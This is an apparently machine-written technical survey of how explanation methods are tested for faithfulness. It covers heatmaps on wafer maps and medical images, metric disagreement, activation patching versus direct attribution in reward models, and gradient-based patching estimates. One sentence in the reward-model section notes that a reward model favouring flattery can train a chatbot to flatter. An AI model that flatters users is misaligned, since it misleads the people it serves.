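Suppose the grid has only two positions and the layer has two feature maps, F₁ = (2, 0) with weight 0.5 and F₂ = (0, 3) with weight −1. The weighted sum is (1, −3). Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the heatmap is (1, 0). The second position counts strongly against the class, but the heatmap leaves it blank. The heatmap is also only as detailed as the grid, which can be very coarse in a late layer.

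RISE needs no access to the inside of the network. It hides random parts of the image, records the network's confidence f in the class each time, and averages the masks, with more weight for those that left the confidence high:

heatmap = (1/N) × Σ f(x × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ

Mᵢ is a mask with values near 1 where the image stays visible and near 0 where it is hidden. A pixel scores high if the network's confidence tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image, so RISE required 4,000 runs of the network, compared with one for rollout.

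The study used the deletion test to compare the heatmaps. The tester sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, then the next highest, until the image is blank, and plots the network's confidence in its original prediction. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better because a good heatmap should rank the decisive pixels highest, so that confidence drops early. If confidence falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over the whole test, the area is 0.5. If it falls steadily to 0.1 over the first fifth of the test and stays there, the area is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

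### The wafer audit

Jia and colleagues trained four kinds of network, three times each, on WM-811K, a public collection with about 173,000 labelled wafer maps in nine classes. ViT-Tiny is a vision transformer, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, and Swin-Tiny is a transformer that keeps its information in a spatial grid, as convolutional networks do. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other three. On deletion, rollout averaged 0.211, and Grad-CAM averaged between 0.432 and 0.525 across its three networks.

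These figures compare different methods on different networks, so they can't show which of the two caused the gap. Jia and colleagues therefore also tried other heatmaps on one of the trained ViT-Tiny networks:

| Heatmap for the same ViT-Tiny network | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 |
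| RISE | 0.093 | 0.818 |

Rollout clearly found pixels that the network depended on, and Grad-CAM did not. Jia and colleagues attribute this to what they call native readout. Rollout uses the attention weights through which the network moves information, whereas Grad-CAM estimates importance from gradients. Attention from the last layer alone scored 0.367, between the scores of the other two methods, so combining the layers also helped.

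Grad-CAM's near-random score of 0.492 on this network may simply reflect a bad choice of layer. Jia and colleagues applied it at the last layer, and the example they show is a blank heatmap. ViT-Tiny computes its prediction from the extra token alone, so the patches can no longer affect the output after the last layer, and their gradients at that point are zero. A blank heatmap ranks the pixels arbitrarily, which would explain the score. An earlier layer might have given a useful heatmap.

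But Grad-CAM also did no better than chance on the two convolutional networks, for which it is a standard choice. It scored 0.486 on ResNet18, against 0.498 for a random heatmap, and 0.544 on DenseNet121, against 0.508. For ResNet18, it highlighted nearly the same corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. RISE scored 0.091 and 0.130 on these networks, so their predictions did depend on pixels that a heatmap could find. Low resolution probably explains much of Grad-CAM's failure. Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 × 2 cells for these small images, so a heatmap made from it can do little more than highlight one quadrant. The standard versions of the convolutional networks shrink an image by the same factor.

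RISE's lead might not carry over to tests that change pixels in other ways, because RISE ranks pixels by blacking out parts of the image and the deletion test also blacks out pixels.

The gap remained when Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison on 140 wafers that all four networks had classified correctly. This addresses another possible objection. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate network, with a balanced accuracy of 80% against 90% for the convolutional ones, and a weaker network might rely on fewer pixels and so be easier to explain.

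### Blur instead of zeros, and a second dataset

On a wafer map, zero is the value of the empty area outside the wafer, so setting a pixel to zero replaces a chip with background. Jia and colleagues also ran the deletion test with blur, which replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. They did this for one trained network of each kind, using only the method they had originally paired with it:

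| Network and method | Random, zeros | Own method, zeros | Own method, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.480 | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.475 | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.498 | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.508 | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The two transformers scored best with zeros, and the two convolutional networks scored best with blur. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves part of it visible, so the network's confidence stays high even when the heatmap marks the right place. That would penalise rollout, which marks small areas precisely.

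The blur result is weaker evidence against rollout than it looks. When pixels were replaced with zeros, random heatmaps scored about the same on all four networks, so the networks were about equally sensitive to losing pixels and their scores can be compared. The blur test had no random heatmaps, so ResNet18's result could reflect either a better heatmap or greater sensitivity to blur. The blur test also did not compare rollout with Grad-CAM on the same network.

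Jia and colleagues then repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of objects and materials such as carpets and transistors. The networks had to label each photograph good or defective. Experts had marked the defects, so the team could also measure how well each heatmap overlapped with them.

| Network and its own method | Deletion, own method | Deletion, RISE | Overlap, own method | Overlap, RISE |
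|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 | 0.206 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 | 0.116 |

Almost all the results changed. RISE, which had been the best method on wafers, did worse than Grad-CAM on three networks. Rollout had the worst deletion score of the four original pairings but overlapped best with the defects. Jia and colleagues offer several explanations, including the networks' earlier training on ordinary photographs, but say they cannot tell from their data which is right. They used only one trained network of each kind in this part.

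The test may have worked badly on these photographs. For DenseNet121 with RISE, the deletion score was 0.938 and the insertion score was 0.937, so the network's confidence in its prediction averaged about 0.94 whether the tester was removing pixels or restoring them. This is possible only if the network stayed confident on images that were mostly blank. That makes sense for a network that looks for defects, because an erased area could look like a large hole in the carpet, which is a defect. If erasing the evidence for a label creates new evidence for the same label, confidence hardly falls, and the deletion score is a poor measure of the heatmap's accuracy.

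### Foot ulcers

Doctors track foot ulcers in people with diabetes by measuring the wound's area. Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025), in *TransUNet-GradCAM*, trained a network to mark the ulcer in a photograph. The network has a transformer between its convolutional layers, so they could apply both Grad-CAM and rollout to it. They compared the two methods on 200 images.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Rollout |
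|---|---|---|
| Share of the heatmap inside the wound | 0.871 | 0.102 |
| Highest point falls on the wound | 0.959 | 0.866 |
| Insertion score minus deletion score | −0.116 | −0.069 |

Grad-CAM matched the wound much better, while rollout scored better on the combined insertion and deletion test by a small but statistically significant margin (p = 0.038). Asare and colleagues conclude that rollout is more faithful to the network's computation and that the two methods are complementary.

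A good heatmap should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score, so the insertion score minus the deletion score should be well above zero. A random heatmap should score about zero if both tests use the same fill, because deleting 30% of the pixels at random leaves the same kind of image as inserting 70% at random. The random heatmaps on the wafers did have nearly equal insertion and deletion scores. By this standard, both methods did worse than chance on the ulcers, where their scores were negative. Asare and colleagues treat a score closer to zero as more faithful, but by that rule a random heatmap would be nearly perfect. Their result therefore doesn't show that rollout found the pixels the network used.

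Grad-CAM's close match with the wound doesn't settle the question either, because the network's output already outlines the wound and a heatmap can look convincing by repeating that outline. Rollout covers only the transformer in the middle of the network, and some information bypasses the transformer through direct connections between the convolutional layers. When Asare and colleagues retrained the network without the transformer, it marked wounds just as accurately. The original network may still have used its transformer, but this result is a reason to doubt that attention weights alone could explain the output.

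### Tests that disagree with one another

The tests meant to settle such conflicts can also disagree, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues compared three measures of faithfulness on tabular data. The first, the prediction gap, slightly changes an explanation's top k features and measures how far the output moves. The second, ablation, alters features in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's performance falls. The third measures how closely a set of explanations resembles the sets from other methods. They used each measure to rank explanations from SHAP and Integrated Gradients with several baselines, and the rankings had little in common.

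They also tested the measures on a case where the correct explanations were known. They took exact explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them between inputs. A sound measure's score should worsen steadily as more explanations are shuffled, but only ablation's did. The similarity measure hardly changed until half of the explanations were in the wrong place, and the prediction gap did not change consistently with the shuffling. This was one simple model on synthetic data, but it suggests that, besides measuring different things, some of the measures can be bad at detecting wrong explanations.

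Rankings also changed with the settings of a single measure. On a dataset of spam emails, Barr and colleagues used the prediction gap to compare Integrated Gradients explanations with different baselines. One baseline ranked first when k was at most 11, another when k was between 12 and 41, and a third for larger k. With one way of altering the features, a random explanation ranked above a real one.

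*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes choosing between tests by their diagnosticity, the probability that a test scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Estimating this requires pairs in which the better explanation is known, so researchers have paired explanations from real methods with random ones. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), sufficiency and comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity. The approach assumes that a real method's explanation is more faithful than a random one, which was doubtful for Grad-CAM on the wafers. A test that can tell a good explanation from a random one may also be unable to rank two good ones.

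The flood study mentioned earlier, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, shows how the fill can skew both the heatmap and the test. Its network marks water in radar images, where water usually looks dark. The researchers made heatmaps by replacing small squares of the image in five ways. When they used the darkest value in the image, the heatmaps highlighted mainly dry land, probably because the network classified the dark squares as water. When they shuffled the pixels within each square, the heatmaps highlighted shorelines.

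The researchers first planned to run the deletion test with random noise, but the network labelled noisy areas as water whatever had been there before. They instead replaced water with the average land value and land with the average water value. Heatmaps that ranked water first did best on this test. This was likely from the start because the score measured how well the network still found the water, and the test replaced the water with land. The researchers also warn that pixel shuffling may have scored well for the wrong reason. In images with small patches of water, shuffling mixes water with land, so the heatmap marks the water even if the network is mainly reacting to the broken shoreline.

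### Fixing and justifying the test

One reply is that these conflicts don't make the tests useless. Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published tests of faithfulness can all be described by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Fixing these choices gives the test a definite answer. In the wafer audit, for example, rollout was better than a random heatmap at finding pixels whose replacement with background lowers the network's confidence. The blur result doesn't contradict this, because blurring is a different replacement. Jia and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and treat faithfulness as a property of the combination of network, explanation method and replacement.

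The reply is right, but the choices are harder to justify than to fix. The tester should justify them by the explanation's purpose before seeing the scores. Otherwise a company could try several fills and report the one that favours its heatmap.

For the wafers, zeros are easier to justify than blur, since they at least remove the failed chip. But they also leave holes in the wafer, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such wafers may be unlike anything in the training data. If an engineer wants to know which failures led the network to report a ring, it would be more natural to turn failed chips into working ones, which would produce a wafer that could really exist. This would test only the failed chips, but those are the ones the engineer is asking about.

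A tester can also check a fill before relying on it. Scoring random heatmaps shows what score to expect by chance, and using a model with a planted shortcut shows whether the test ranks a heatmap known to be right above others. An even quicker check is to run the network once on an image made entirely of the fill. If the network still returns the original label with high confidence, as the networks trained to find defects may well have done, the deletion test needs a different fill.

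## Direct attribution and patching inside a reward model

Explanation methods can also score parts of a network instead of parts of its input. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) applied two such methods to reward models, which grade chatbot answers. For one pair of answers, direct attribution scored the last layers highest, while activation patching scored the first layers highest.

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r, for the quality of the answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The usual training method turns the gap between two scores into a probability that answer y is the preferred one:

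P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

A gap of 2, for example, means a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make this probability high for the answers that were preferred. Developers then train a chatbot to give answers with high rewards, so a reward model that favours flattery can lead to a chatbot that flatters.

### Splitting the reward among components

The two reward models in the study are transformers with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer has an attention component and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Every component adds a vector to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. The reward depends on the final total h for the last token of the answer:

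h = embedding + attn₀ + mlp₀ + … + attn₃₁ + mlp₃₁

r = w · h + c

The embedding is the vector for the token itself, w is a fixed list of weights, and c is a constant. Because h is a sum, the reward splits into one part for each component. Direct attribution reports these parts:

score of a component = w · (the vector it adds)

If w is (1, 2) and a component adds (3, −1), the component's score is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. To explain why one answer beat another, an analyst can subtract the component's score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one.

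Before applying w, the network rescales h to a standard size by a factor that depends on all the components together. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, kept the sum exact for a language model by fixing the scale at its value in the original run. Nadaf leaves the rescaling out of the attribution, so the scores may not add up exactly to the reward.

### Patching in both directions

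Activation patching, as mentioned earlier, copies a component's value from one run of the model into another and measures the change in the output.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Noising copies an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. If the model stops answering "Rome", the original activation was necessary for that answer. Denoising copies an activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run. If the model now answers "Rome", the copied activation was sufficient to restore that answer. With a reward model, the preferred answer takes the place of the Colosseum prompt, and the rejected answer takes the place of the Louvre prompt.

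The two directions of patching can identify different components. If the output is right only when A and B both carry the right information, corrupting either one breaks the good run, but restoring only one doesn't repair the bad run. If either A or B is enough, restoring one repairs the bad run, but corrupting only one leaves the good run intact, so an analyst who only corrupts good runs would conclude that neither component matters.

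### The reward-lens comparison

Nadaf studied two public reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using pairs of answers from the RewardBench test collection. Nadaf applied direct attribution to about 695 pairs per model. In each of the three categories with 200 pairs (helpfulness, safety and correctness), the last MLP was among the ten highest-scoring components for at least 192 pairs.

Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for direct attribution. (A later section covers attribution patching, a faster estimate based on gradients.) Nadaf patched only the first pair in each of these categories, which makes three pairs per model and six in all, and only in the noising direction. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the top components were:

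| Rank | Direct attribution | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31 (5.60) | MLP 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP 30 (1.90) | MLP 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP 29 (0.91) | Attention 0 (6.09) |

Nadaf then ranked all 64 components by the size of each score and correlated the two rankings:

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
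| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The contrast between early and late layers varied between pairs. On Skywork's correctness pair, patching ranked attention components in layers 11, 9 and 14, in the middle of the network, highest.

Nadaf reports a p-value of 0.0002 for the correlation of −0.445. That calculation treats the 64 components as independent observations, although they belong to one network, and it doesn't measure how the correlation would vary across other pairs. Three pairs are enough to show that a high direct attribution doesn't guarantee a large patching effect, but too few to establish that the two methods generally give opposite rankings.

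### How a backup creates the conflict

Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy, meaning that other components make up for the loss of a late one. Three components are enough to show how this works. An early component E is on (1) in the good run and off (0) in the bad run. Component A writes 5 to the score when E is on. Component B is a backup, which writes 5 when E is on but A is silent:

A = 5 × E

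B = 5 × E if A = 0, otherwise 0

score = A + B

In the good run, A contributes the entire score of 5. If an analyst removes A, B contributes 5 instead, so the score doesn't change. Removing E stops both A and B from contributing, which lowers the score by 5.

| Component | Direct attribution | Loss when corrupted in the good run | Gain when restored in the bad run |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 5 | 5 |
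| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score came directly from A, even though A wasn't necessary for it, while E was necessary but contributed nothing directly. The first two columns have a rank correlation of −0.5 (with tied components sharing their average rank), so a negative correlation like Nadaf's can occur even when both methods are correct. Restoring A in the bad run does show its importance, which is a good reason to patch in both directions.

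McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They expected that removing a layer's output would lower the answer's score by at least as much as the layer had directly contributed, because the removal might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the original answer, and some late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less.

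Backups usually replace only part of the loss, about 70% in that study according to Heimersheim and Nanda. If B wrote 3.5 instead of 5, removing A would lower the reward by 1.5, so patching would detect A but greatly understate its contribution.

An analyst can search for backups by removing the main component and then retesting the others. In the example, removing B doesn't change the score while A works, but lowers it by 5 once A is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks components by this increase in effect. The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model in which others had already identified backup attention heads. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model.

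Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a later component already opposes an earlier one in the intact model, and that removing the earlier one also removes this opposition. This disputes the idea that backups stay inactive until something fails. Suppose component A adds 8 to the score and a later component always subtracts 3/8 of whatever A adds, here 3. The score is 5. Removing A removes both contributions, so the score falls by 5, although direct attribution gave A 8.

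To distinguish the two accounts, researchers changed the strength of a signal in steps instead of deleting it. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas a standing counterweight should respond in proportion to the signal. The researchers tested 81 later parts of the network, mostly single neurons, in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of these parts, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of each part's range. This is good evidence for counterweights in that task, but the researchers chose parts that write words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Either mechanism would make patching and direct attribution disagree.

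### What a backup cannot explain

Redundancy can't explain the result for MLP 31, which direct attribution ranked first. MLP 31 is the last component to add to the residual stream, and only the rescaling and the weighted sum come after it, so no later component can compensate for its loss. If patching replaces its output at the last token with its output at the last token of the other answer, the change in reward should be close to the difference between its direct scores for the two answers. Yet Nadaf describes the patching effects of the late MLPs as near zero.

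One possible cause is how the library aligns answers of different lengths. It copies values position by position and stops at the end of the shorter answer. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its original value. The reward depends only on that token, so patching MLP 31 has no effect, whatever MLP 31 contributed. If the rejected answer is longer, the preferred answer's last token receives a value from the middle of the rejected one. Another possibility is that the 5.60 is for the preferred answer alone and MLP 31 added nearly as much to the rejected one. An easy check would be to patch MLP 31 again with the answers aligned at their last tokens, where the two methods should nearly agree.

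The high scores for the early layers are also hard to interpret. Patching MLP 0 changed the reward by 30.31, while the average reward gap between the two answers in Skywork's helpfulness pairs was 6.4. If the patch had only made the preferred answer resemble the rejected one, the reward should have changed by about the size of the gap at most. Unless this pair had an unusually large gap, the model probably scored the mixture of the two answers far outside the range between their original scores.

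A large effect for MLP 0 may also have little to do with preferences. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, disregard the first layers when they look for the source of factual answers in GPT-2, because its first MLP strongly affects the output regardless of the task. The first MLP in these reward models may do the same.

### Should patching decide?

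Nadaf recommends direct attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims. The argument for patching is that it intervenes on the model and records what happens, including how later components respond. Direct attribution gives E a score of 0 even though the whole output depends on it. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if a component fails needs the patching result.

But direct attribution also describes an intervention. McGrath and colleagues show that, with the scale fixed, it equals the effect of changing one component while all the others keep their original values. If an analyst removes A in the example and holds B at 0, the score falls by 5, which matches A's direct attribution. Ordinary patching lets B change in response. The two methods therefore disagree because they are different experiments on the same model, and the analyst has to decide whether the other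 components should be allowed to change. Heimersheim and Nanda describe path patching, which combines the two by letting a change reach only one chosen later component.

Patching results can also change with the method's settings, such as how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found three attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", patching missed most of these heads. When they corrupted the first mention of each name instead, almost every version of patching found all three. Each corruption removes different information, and patching detects the components that handle the information removed.

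A preferred and a rejected answer can differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, which makes it hard to connect a reward model's patching results to any one of these. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used much more closely matched pairs to study how language models read computer code. They changed one or two places in a short program, for example from "even" to "odd" in a comment, and kept the number of tokens the same so that they could patch in both directions without misaligning the text. A similar pair for a reward model might differ only in one false statement, which would make its patching results much easier to connect to accuracy.

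The output measure can also hide a component. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the corrupted run gave the correct name an average probability of 0.03. Patching in a head that works against the correct name could therefore lower that average by at most 0.03, and one such head went undetected. It was detectable from the difference between the raw scores of the correct and wrong names. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer this difference, but warn that it can produce false positives. The corrupted model usually gives the wrong name a high score, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that score and appear to help. Similarly, when an analyst corrupts a good run of a reward model, a patch that garbles the answer may lower the reward and make the component look necessary.

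Patched values may also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. On ordinary sentences, the three name-copying heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the second "John", the heads gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads then recovered only about half of the lost difference between the two names' scores. When the researchers instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", restoring the same heads recovered all of it. They suggest that noise breaks the mechanism under study.

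Setting a component to zero can be just as artificial. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 2 for a matching false one. Changing the 6 to the midpoint, 4, removes the "true" signal, and changing it to 2 reverses that signal. Zero is twice as far from the midpoint as 2, so it signals "false" more strongly than the false statement did. Ahmad and colleagues therefore treat setting a value to zero, replacing it with an average and copying it from another input as different strengths of one intervention. Nadaf's library can flag patched values that would be unusual in ordinary runs, but the comparison with direct attribution used the standard patcher.

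### When a patch removes the problem under study

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose direct attribution over patching for a different reason. They gave language models a few worked examples with a hidden arithmetic operator, such as 8 ? 6 = 14 and 3 ? 5 = 8, and made one example follow another rule, such as 7 ? 2 = 5. The models often adopted the minority rule. The researchers wanted to find the late-layer attention heads that handled this conflict badly.

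They argue that patching would give false positives. An early head may pass on information about the misleading example. Replacing its value with one from a run without that example improves the answer, but only because the later heads no longer have a conflict to resolve. Direct attribution instead measures what each head contributes given the conflicting evidence it received. If a head favours the correct rule by 2 when all the examples agree and by 0.5 when one is misleading, its susceptibility score is the difference, 1.5.

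The patching result would correctly show that the early head affects the answer, but it would be misleading as evidence that this head resolves conflicts. Jiao and colleagues preferred direct attribution but acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee causal influence, so they disabled the heads it had identified to support their causal claim. In the smallest model, disabling five heads raised accuracy on the conflicting examples by 10.3% in relative terms, while disabling five random heads lowered it by 0.9%. In the three larger models, the gains ranged from 0.9% to 4.3%, and some were smaller than their margins of error, though disabling random heads lowered accuracy in every model.

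### Testing SHAP on internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) judged several attribution methods against measured effects in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their autoencoder represented layer 7 of GPT-2 small with 32,768 features.

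They trained small classifiers to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, then explained the classifiers with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input. For comparison, they raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its raw score for "wonderful" minus its raw score for "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations across 116 features for the nonlinear classifier.

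| Method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two values of 0.28 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of causal faithfulness.

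The results don't show that SHAP explained the classifiers badly, because SHAP explained a classifier's prediction, while the intervention test measured GPT-2's choice of next word. The experiment also included a linear classifier, for which SHAP can be calculated exactly and all three methods give identical scores. Those scores still had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the intervention's effect and −0.05 with its sign. Since the scores were exact for the classifier, the mismatch must come from differences between the classifier and GPT-2, or between what SHAP measures and what the intervention changes.

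The second difference probably explains much of the failure to predict direction. For the linear classifier, Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP scores over 2,000 sentences, which gives

average score = weight × (feature's average in the 2,000 sentences − its average in 100 baseline sentences)

Both sets of sentences came from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is close to zero and its sign is mostly due to chance. A feature's weight in the classifier gives the direction in which raising that feature moves the output. The intervention raised each feature, so the weight was the more suitable prediction. The weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects.

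SHAP scores for individual sentences avoid this averaging problem. In a separate test, the researchers set active features to zero, one at a time, and compared the signed effects with these scores. The correlations averaged 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the nonlinear one, so individual scores still predicted GPT-2's behaviour poorly.

In the last test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so they knew what caused the change in sentiment. After they added a phrase that expressed an opinion, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. After they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, it did so 52% of the time, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many features, none large enough to stand out. If so, the lack of a high-scoring feature after a deletion doesn't mean that the deleted word had no effect.

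## When a fast estimate contradicts the measurement it stands for

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, so testing every neuron of a large model is rarely practical. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of those runs. Because that is its only purpose, the estimate is wrong if the two conflict, even if activation patching is itself a poor measure of importance.

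### The estimate and its error

Write a for a component's value in one run, a′ for its value in the other, and M(a) for the model's output as that value changes. Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a). Attribution patching multiplies the change in the value by the gradient:

estimate = (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a, taken at a

If the component consists of many numbers, the estimate is the sum of these products. Apart from its sign, the estimate is gradient times input with the other run's value as the baseline instead of zero.

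Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a method that takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass in total to estimate the effect of patching each component. Actually patching each attention head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token text would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

The formula assumes that the output follows a straight line between the two values. When it curves, Taylor's theorem gives the error:

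true effect = estimate + ½ (a′ − a)² × M″(a) + remainder

M″(a) is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes, and the remainder comes from changes in the curvature along the way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, turn the second-order term into a warning sign:

reliability score = |second-order term| / |estimate|

Suppose M(a) = a − 2a² and a is patched from 0 to 1. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is +1. The true effect is M(1) − M(0) = −1, so the estimate has the wrong sign. The curvature is −4, so the second-order term is −2. Adding it to the estimate gives the correct −1. The reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate, 2/1 = 2. Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate, and above 1 the missing term is large enough to reverse the sign.

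The correction is exact here only because the curvature is constant. It fails for M(a) = 1 − e^(−5a), patched from 0 to 1, where the true effect is 0.99, the estimate is 5 and the second-order term is −12.5. The corrected value is −7.5, which is further from the true effect than the original estimate. Zhang and Wang split the patch into K equal steps and correct each step from its own starting point, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². In this example, five steps give 0.79 and ten give 0.95.

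The estimate misses nearly all of the effect in the other direction, from 1 back to 0, as gradient times input did for this function in the first section. The score of 2.5 flags the estimate as unreliable, but a one-step correction only brings it to −0.12, because the curvature at the starting point gives too little information to fix it.

### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component. They compared the curvature of the whole network's response with the curvature of a neuron's activation function, which converts its input into its output. Across three models, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Corrections based on the activation function's curvature left errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

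The conclusion holds for the output of an attention head because the network adds this output to the residual stream, so any curvature must arise later. For neurons, some of Zhang and Wang's own results suggest otherwise. Patching a neuron just before or just after its activation function has the same true effect, yet in the language model Pythia-2.8B, the median error of attribution patching was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it. Only the neuron's own activation function lies between those two points, so it probably causes most of the error.

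The low correlation is compatible with this, because a neuron's contribution to the network's curvature is its local curvature multiplied by how strongly the output depends on that neuron. If two neurons both have a local curvature of 2, and the output depends on them with strengths of 3 and 0.1, they add 6 and 0.2 to the network's curvature. The local correction that Zhang and Wang tested leaves out this multiplier, which may explain part of its huge errors. An analyst can avoid much of the problem by patching neurons after the activation function.

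Earlier fixes dealt with particular causes of error. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP**, found that attribution patching misses components when attention weights are close to 0 or 1, where they hardly respond to small changes. They recalculate those weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network. They also found that opposite effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.5. If the estimate overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05. They therefore repeat the estimate with one layer's gradients switched off at a time and average the absolute values of the results.

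*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a value x enters a product twice, as 4x × 5x. Changing x from 3 to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts 360. The paper's method divides such gradients by two, which is exact here only because the new value is zero. If x falls from 3 to 2 instead, the product drops by 100. The gradient predicts 120, half of that is 60, and the second-order correction gives exactly 100. However, the method is meant to estimate the effect of changing several components together, so it can differ from single-component patching without being wrong.

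*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same amount of compute as attribution patching but changes the backward pass, for example by treating attention weights as constants. On the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.006, and RelP's at 0.956. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their main comparison because it works at a different level of detail, so it isn't clear which of the two is more accurate.

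### Screen, flag and correct

Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with attribution patching and correcting the estimates only for those with a high reliability score. They tested the correction itself on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included completing factual statements and the sentences about John and Mary from the previous section. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

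| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for names, apart from the one-step overshoot on Pythia-410M. One head in GPT-2 small had the 7th largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

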